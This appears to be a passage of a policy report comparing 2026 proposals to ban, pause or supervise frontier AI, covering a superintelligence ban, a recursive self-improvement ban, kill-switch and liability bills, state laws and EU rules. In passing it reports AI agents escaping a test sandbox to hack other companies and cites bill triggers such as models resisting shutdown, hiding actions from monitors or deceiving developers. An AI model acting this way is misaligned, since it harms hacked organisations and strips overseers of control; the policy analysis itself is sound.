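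These endorsements matter because both men work for companies the bill would stop. They don't show how common the view is in the industry, though. Many more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but that statement asked only for the ability to slow down, and a signatory could easily think a permanent ban goes too far.

Raus would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and amend them narrowly where necessary. This would avoid having to define superintelligence. But the main federal law against hacking punishes intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. Raus's approach would need at least one important amendment, to hold developers responsible for crimes their agents commit without instructions. These laws would also apply only after the harm, which is reasonable for fraud but would not help if the harm were a permanent loss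 of control.

### China and the international clauses

Raus also argues that China would not obey an American ban and that companies like DeepSeek would keep improving while American defenders did not. The sponsors answer that the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

The clauses set a goal for the government, but they cannot make another country agree. The ban and the pause would apply even if China did not stop. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, an 18-month American pause would probably let them take the lead unless they slowed down too. Export controls could delay them by limiting their supply of chips. The sponsors could have made the pause depend on China's response, but that would be little use to someone who thinks American companies are close to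 causing a catastrophe by themselves.

### One department in charge

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article written before the bill's full text was public, accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous but also raises concerns about the regulator. It notes that the Postal Service lost $9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, lost almost $600 million, but concedes that these figures do not prove an AI regulator would fail. They are poor evidence because a postal service can lose money by delivering letters to remote places at a low price, which has little to do with whether officials can judge a safety test.

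Its warning about politics is more persuasive. One department would write the rules, review the models and decide which ones the public could use. A president can normally fire a cabinet secretary, and so could press the department to approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. If the bill became law soon, President Trump, who dismisses warnings about AI, would choose the first secretary. An independent commission with members from both parties would be harder for a president to control, though it might take longer to act.

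The sponsors can reply that power over AI is already concentrated in companies whose leaders nobody elected. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," Sanders said when introducing the bill. Voters can remove a president and companies can challenge a department in court, which are advantages over leaving the decision to executives. But both remedies are slow. A company whose model the department wrongly blocked for a year might never recover its position, even if it won its case.

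### The bill's chances

President Trump opposes the bill, and the Republican majorities in Congress had struggled to agree even on milder rules when its sponsors introduced it. On 22 September, the day before the bill's introduction, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so official documents now refer to all AI by almost the same term that the bill uses for the kind it would ban.

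If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The bill also lapses with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They have said it should be a top priority for a Democratic Congress. For now, it may do more to influence elections than to slow any company. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

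### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November Casar began to promote a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Reason reports that in a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. He had not introduced one by then.

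A narrow ban would avoid many of the problems of the larger bill. Companies could keep selling their current models and training new ones. The government would not need a cabinet department or a test for superintelligence. The ban would restrict only the use of AI most likely to make progress too fast for people to follow.

Congress would still have to define which uses of AI in AI research to ban. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. A law against any use of AI in AI research would forbid ordinary programming tools. If the law banned only research with no human involvement, a company could automate all the work as long as one person signed off on it.

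A limit on the automated share of research would fall between those extremes, but it could become outdated before Congress passed it. A 25% limit would have looked generous in March, when Anthropic's share was 1%, but the company's share exceeded 25% five months later. The share is also easy to manipulate. If an AI does ten hours of work and a person approves it in ten minutes, the company could call the project either automated or supervised.

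A paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several industry researchers, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, suggests some of the measurements a ban would need. They signed in a personal capacity. InfoCom reports that they want auditors inside the leading companies and mandatory reports on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, how companies divide their research spending, and when AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. They also propose limiting the growth of capabilities and creating a power to interrupt risky experiments.

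The paper stops short of proposing a ban, partly because its authors are unsure that automated research would cause runaway progress. Shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could all slow it. Reporting would let a government see whether they were doing so before it decided to prohibit anything. But if AI did compress years of progress into months, a government that waited for the figures before drafting a law would probably be too late. It would be safer to pass a limit first and have it take effect automatically when the reported figures reached a set level.

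### The data centre moratorium

Sanders had already tried to slow AI with S. 4214, a bill he introduced on 25 March 2026 that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing the proposal. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It has not become law, and it too expires on 3 January.

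It is much easier to see whether someone is building a data centre than whether a model is superintelligent. A moratorium on new data centres would also address local complaints about electricity and the environment, which a ban on superintelligence would not. But it would stop a hospital's data centre as well as an AI laboratory's unless the law made an exception, and developers could still train new models in existing data centres.

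Gan's model of three racing laboratories gives a rough idea of how much time a moratorium could buy. In its main case, the takeoff to AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months, because growing computing power doubles the pace of research every year. If computing power stopped growing at the start, the same amount of research would take

(12 / ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 31.7 months

A complete freeze would therefore add about 14 months. But if the laboratories responded by moving the 45% of their computing power that serves customers into research, they would need only about 23 months. No company would want to give up all its revenue, but one that expected to win the race might give up some.

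A ban on construction would also not be a complete freeze, because companies could still finish data centres already under way, replace old chips with faster ones, or build abroad. The delay would probably be shorter than the calculation suggests, at least in the first year or two.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's Senate office, quotes AI executives in support of the bill. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Hassabis and Amodei were describing an international slowdown, so their statements only weakly support a moratorium in one country.

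The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* opposes the moratorium, arguing that earlier technologies destroyed some jobs but created more and better-paid ones, and that China is not slowing down. The point about jobs may well be right, but earlier technologies such as the car could not design better versions of themselves, so it does not answer Sanders's other worry, that AI will soon be smarter than people.

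### Other proposals in the United States and Britain

Other Democrats have proposals that are not yet bills before Congress. Representative Ro Khanna, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, has published a framework for AI policy.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban on superintelligence with the support of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Sobel's proposal is not law either, and bills from individual MPs seldom pass without government support.

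A British ban would matter more than the size of the country's AI industry suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google could move the work to California, which has no ban. If the United States passed one too, Google would have to move the work much further from its headquarters and from many of the people who do it.

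## Laws and bills to supervise AI developers

Most members of Congress who want to regulate AI would let developers keep building it under supervision. Congress had passed none of their bills by early December 2026, so most of developers' specific duties come from state laws. California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Nearly all these measures concern how a company behaves while it develops AI, and few would require it to slow down.

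Lawmakers have several tools short of a ban. Disclosure rules make a company publish its safety framework or test results, and incident reporting rules make it tell the government when something goes wrong. External audits have outsiders check the company's claims about itself. Licensing requires a company to get official permission to do business. A shutdown order lets an official stop a model that is already running. Liability makes a company pay for harm, or exposes its managers to prosecution.

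Only licensing and shutdown orders can stop a company directly. The other tools can still slow it down, because a developer that expects an audit or a lawsuit may test a model for longer.

### Government tests before release

The oldest of the federal bills is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the government for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

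The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the testing programme, and a developer that refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The department runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has staff who can do the classified testing.

The bill would require companies to take the test but sets no passing mark. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including a licensing requirement.

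Such testing could delay a model's release by as long as the test lasts. It would not delay training, and the company could keep using the model for its own research while officials tested it. The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is far more detailed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that they released on 4 June, and they introduced it on 23 July. Companies would take on more duties as they grew:

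| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | A public report on each new model; a report to the government within 72 hours of a critical safety incident |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit of whether the company follows it, registration, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
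| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | A government-licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds. Safe Superintelligence, which intends to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, could therefore spend many billions and stay in the lowest tier, where it would have no duty to have a safety framework.

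The computing threshold could also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it, so a developer could eventually train an equally capable model below the threshold and not be covered.

The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier has to judge whether the framework is good enough, which the voluntary White House accord doesn't require of its auditors. But the bill's standard is that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a sizeable chance of disaster.

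Under the bill, a verifier could recommend corrections to a model but could not stop it. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about the recommendations, and the Commerce Department would decide when corrections are compulsory. Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a disaster, although one that approved an unsafe model could lose its licence.

#### The emergency order

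One section of the bill could halt development. The secretary of commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must be that the model would cause this harm by doing one of three things, though it need not have done any of them yet:

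- helping someone make or release a weapon, with help that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding of danger. Together, the first two orders could stop a model for about four and a half months, three times as long as Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next model. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

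An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not evade it by distilling the model into a new one. But it would bind only one developer and those working with it, so rivals could continue their work without slowing down.

The same section would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If officials did this again because of such a risk, the order would be unenforceable. Developers would gain the right to a hearing and an appeal. The public would depend on the secretary's willingness to act, and the secretary answers to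 the president, who currently calls warnings of AI takeover a hoax.

### Kill switches and rogue agents

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would cover companies that sell access to a model and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the model took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from producing output and shut it down, and would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

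Under the House "kill switch" bill, the department could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might only slow the model down or suspend some accounts. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power more broadly, as one to shut down models "that the government deems too dangerous".

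Fines would reach $20 million a day for ignoring an order and $2 million a day for other violations. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so even the larger fine would be only about 11% of its revenue. Paying it might cost the company less than switching off its best-selling model. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would make it harder for the company to keep paying the fine instead of complying.

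OpenAI's control room can already stop a research job within 35 seconds, so the shutdown requirement is technically realistic for models on a company's own servers. But a company that has released a model's parameters cannot shut down other people's copies.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations defend themselves against rogue AI agents, but it would not affect how fast anyone develops AI. The bill, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them and revoking their access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026)). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts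 to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Making developers pay for hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires intent. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

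On 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

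Hawley thinks companies that expected to be liable for damage would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Liability could slow a careless company more than a careful one, which is an advantage over a fixed delay. But a court would have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and developers would have to guess until it did.

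Victims also need to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI worked it out, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. Liability therefore works better alongside compulsory reporting. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards, while Hawley concentrated on liability (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

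Hawley also opposes an antitrust exemption for AI companies, saying "No to them colluding any further." His bill would give each company a reason to be careful, but without an exemption, companies that agreed to slow down together would lack legal protection.

### The state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and would have required them to have a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a much less strict bill that relies mainly on disclosure. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

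SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines reach $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

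New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The audits begin in 2028.

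None of the three laws requires a developer to wait for official approval. They slow a company only as much as its own published framework does. A company that promises to delay an unsafe model can be penalized for breaking that promise, but it can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February.

### One break-in under eight measures

Suppose a developer's agent breaks into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The measures would have very different consequences:

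| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | After the break-in | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | In a Senate committee | No special duty, though government tests might have revealed the danger if the model was due for release | Could delay releases |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Report within 72 hours; suspension only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Could stop one developer's training |
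| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Probably nothing, because it happened in a test | Could stop a model in use |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | The victim might have noticed sooner | None |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in the Senate | Lawsuits or prosecution if safeguards were unreasonable | Indirect, through the fear of liability |
| California SB 53 | In force | Probably no report unless someone was hurt | Little |
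| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Report within 72 hours if it counts as a critical safety incident | Little |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | From 2028, auditors could ask whether the company followed its rules | Little |

California's law requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition but does not define loss of control. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, interprets the term to cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox.

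Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report by about 29 May, nearly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and by 26 May an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet without permission. After receiving the report, the government could have ordered an immediate outside assessment. If the 72 hours had begun only on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, the report would have been due two days after the company told the public.

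An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The agents took over 41 servers and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But the secretary would need to find only a serious risk of that much damage, and a group of agents that had already broken into one company might have posed such a risk. The secretary would probably have issued an order if they shared Amodei's fear of an internet-wide botnet, but not if they shared Trump's view.

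The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the text dates from 13 July, before the public knew that OpenAI was involved. The exclusion makes sense for a test that stays in its sandbox, where developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applied.

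OpenAI would face the greatest risk under the AI Agent Accountability Act. It knew its models could hack, because it was testing how well they could do it. It had switched off their usual safeguards, and staff let the test continue after the June alert. Anthropic would have a better defence, because an outside company's configuration mistake had connected Anthropic's models to the internet. But it would have to explain why nobody checked.

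Some people are suing OpenAI rather than waiting for Congress to act. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued under California's hacking law. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and Sam Altman personally, and is asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", Dickinson Wright reports. If the court agreed, the lawsuit would slow OpenAI more than all three state laws do.

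### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state regulation by executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them.

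An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the White House still needed Congress and repeated its request in a policy framework in March 2026. Democrats including Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the December order from taking effect (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

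Obernolte and Trahan proposed that states give up some of their powers in exchange for the federal government taking on real duties. For three years, their June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. The override would have covered a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

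The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, with no end date, that would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws such as those on fraud.

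The sponsors want a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026)). A uniform standard would matter more if the state laws contradicted each other. A company can largely satisfy all three by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor every year, which isn't a great burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for the future, since other states may write conflicting rules.

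The bill's pre-emption clause has no delayed start, but companies would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. If courts applied the clause to existing state laws, California's rules could lapse months before the federal ones replaced them. A state could argue that the duties it already imposes are not "new", but the sponsors' summary would weaken that argument.

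Trahan has been reworking the bill since the election. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The audits could show Congress how fast AI research was accelerating, but would not limit it.

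### What the companies say and what they spend

Developers have become more supportive of regulation since 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic said the benefits of that bill's final version probably outweighed its drawbacks. The company endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, while OpenAI asked California to accept companies' compliance with federal or European rules instead. Both companies welcomed the RAISE Act and also asked for a federal law. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the Illinois law too.

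In June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The company calls this "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Like the FRONTIER Act, the plan uses state rules as a model for national ones. Anthropic's Amodei would go further by leaving states free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas.

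OpenAI did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment on the AI Kill Switch Act (*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). Palo Alto Networks, Infoblox and GoDaddy support the Stop Rogue AI Act. All three could gain customers from it, because the first two sell network security and GoDaddy sells the domain names that agents might use to identify themselves. OpenAI is fighting a nonprofit's hacking lawsuit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model.

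Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. These are also among the measures that would slow a company least. Amodei is an exception among developers because he also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model and limit how fast companies improve their models.

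In its lobbying reports, a company must list the bills it lobbied on, but it gives only one spending total for each quarter and need not say which side it took. The records do not show what companies ask for in private or, for example, how much OpenAI spent on the FRONTIER Act. In 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

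OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that favors a single, light national standard for AI regulation and raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, when he ran for Congress. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act, but Brockman, giving as an individual, helped fund the campaign against its sponsor.

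Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. These figures are from early in the campaign, so they understate what the industry spent by November. They also show that the companies disagree, so it is hard to describe them as a single AI lobby.

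### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties that Congress is still discussing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

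Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. The Commission can also require a developer to limit a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it.

The AI Act applies only if a company offers a model in Europe, so it might not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act explicitly addresses internal use. Neither limits the pace of research, though a developer that lost access to European customers would have less money for it.

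### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and at least 11 in the Senate.

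The bills have some Republican support. Moran, Lawler and Hawley have each backed one, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Moran will also help lead a new House caucus on AI safety, which intends to investigate incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, has been revising a 2023 safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

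The supporters do not yet agree on one bill. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework focuses on reporting incidents, including unsafe recursive self-improvement, while Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead model testing. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with fines. Lawmakers have also not decided whether federal rules should override state rules (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

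Requirements for disclosure, incident reporting and audits have the best chance of becoming law. The White House accord, which Trump signed, already calls for outside audits and acknowledges that its terms might become law. His approval would be harder to win for a power to stop a model, though the idea has support from Obernolte, a Republican, as well as from Democrats. A limit on the speed of development is much less likely while Trump is president.

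Obernolte had hoped to get the FRONTIER Act a hearing in November and combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless it becomes law by then, as will the bills to ban superintelligence. State legislatures may act first. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect two days before the new Congress meets.
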